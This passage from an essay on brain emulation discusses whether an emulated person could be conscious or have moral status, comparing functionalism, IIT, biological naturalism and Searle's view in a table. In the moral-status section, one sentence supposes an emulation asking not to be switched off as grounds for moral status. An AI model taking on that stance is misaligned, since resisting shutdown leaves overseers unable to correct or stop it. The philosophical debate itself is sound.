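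Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He thinks the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the errors. It does this for signals from inside the body too, which helps keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. On his account, emotions come from this regulation, so they feel good or bad depending on how well it is working. Living cells also constantly rebuild themselves, which computers don't do. Seth argues that you can't separate what a living thing does from what it is made of.

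This may well explain why animals have the feelings they do, but it is weaker evidence that nothing else could have feelings. Until the twentieth century, only living things could play a full game of chess, but computers can now play it without any living tissue. Seth says his arguments make conscious AI less plausible but do not rule it out.

He allows two possibilities for intelligence. Computers may achieve the same things as brains by simulating them closely enough, or some biological forms of intelligence may never be simulated adequately. Examples of the second would be abilities that people have and even very detailed simulations lack, but nobody has yet simulated a human brain in enough detail to look for them.

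Many cognitive scientists hold the related view that thinking depends on a body and its surroundings. People count on their fingers, turn objects over to recognise them and leave their keys by the door so they don't have to remember them. A brain simulated without senses or muscles would lose much of this.

If the body matters because of the signals it exchanges with the brain, modellers can simulate the body too, including a heartbeat, hormones and tired muscles, along with a room full of objects. Kanai and Ma say that a simulation has to include whatever parts of the body and surroundings the mind depends on. The simulated person could then count on simulated fingers and get the right answer. The person could also bake simulated bread, but nobody outside the simulation could eat it. With a robot body, the person could bake real bread.

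Adding a body doesn't satisfy Searle. He imagines that, unknown to the man in the room, some of the Chinese symbols come from a robot's camera and others move its arms, and he argues that the man is still only shuffling symbols. A simulated body also doesn't satisfy someone who thinks consciousness requires a real metabolism, because a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. For intelligence, a simulated body is enough if it gives the brain the right signals at the right times.

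### Would an emulated person matter morally?

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. If so, the theories have very different consequences for an emulation that behaves just like a person.

| View | Could it be as intelligent as a person? | Would it have moral status? |
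|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes | Yes, if it reproduces the right organisation |
| IIT | Yes | No on an ordinary computer, but possibly on brain-like hardware |
| Biological naturalism | Perhaps, though some abilities may depend on biology | No, unless the system is alive |
| Searle's view | In behaviour, yes, but without understanding | No, if it is conscious of nothing because it only runs a program |

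If IIT is right, moving an emulation from an ordinary computer to brain-like hardware could give it moral status without changing what it said. It would say it was conscious on either machine, so its testimony couldn't show whether it was. Some philosophers base moral status on having goals and making choices rather than on consciousness. For them, an emulation that planned its future and asked not to be switched off might have moral status even if it felt nothing.

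Experts disagree widely about machine consciousness. *AI and Consciousness*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, reports that Chalmers argued in 2023 for about 25 percent confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade, and that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2025 that AI systems are already conscious. On most functionalist views, a brain emulation would be a stronger candidate for consciousness than a language model, because it would copy the internal organisation of something that is certainly conscious.

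In 2014 Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulation has the same mental properties as the original brain, and treat it accordingly. This caution could matter early, because researchers would probably run many faulty emulations before they emulated a healthy person. If functionalists are right, some of those faulty emulations might be confused or in pain and unable to say so.
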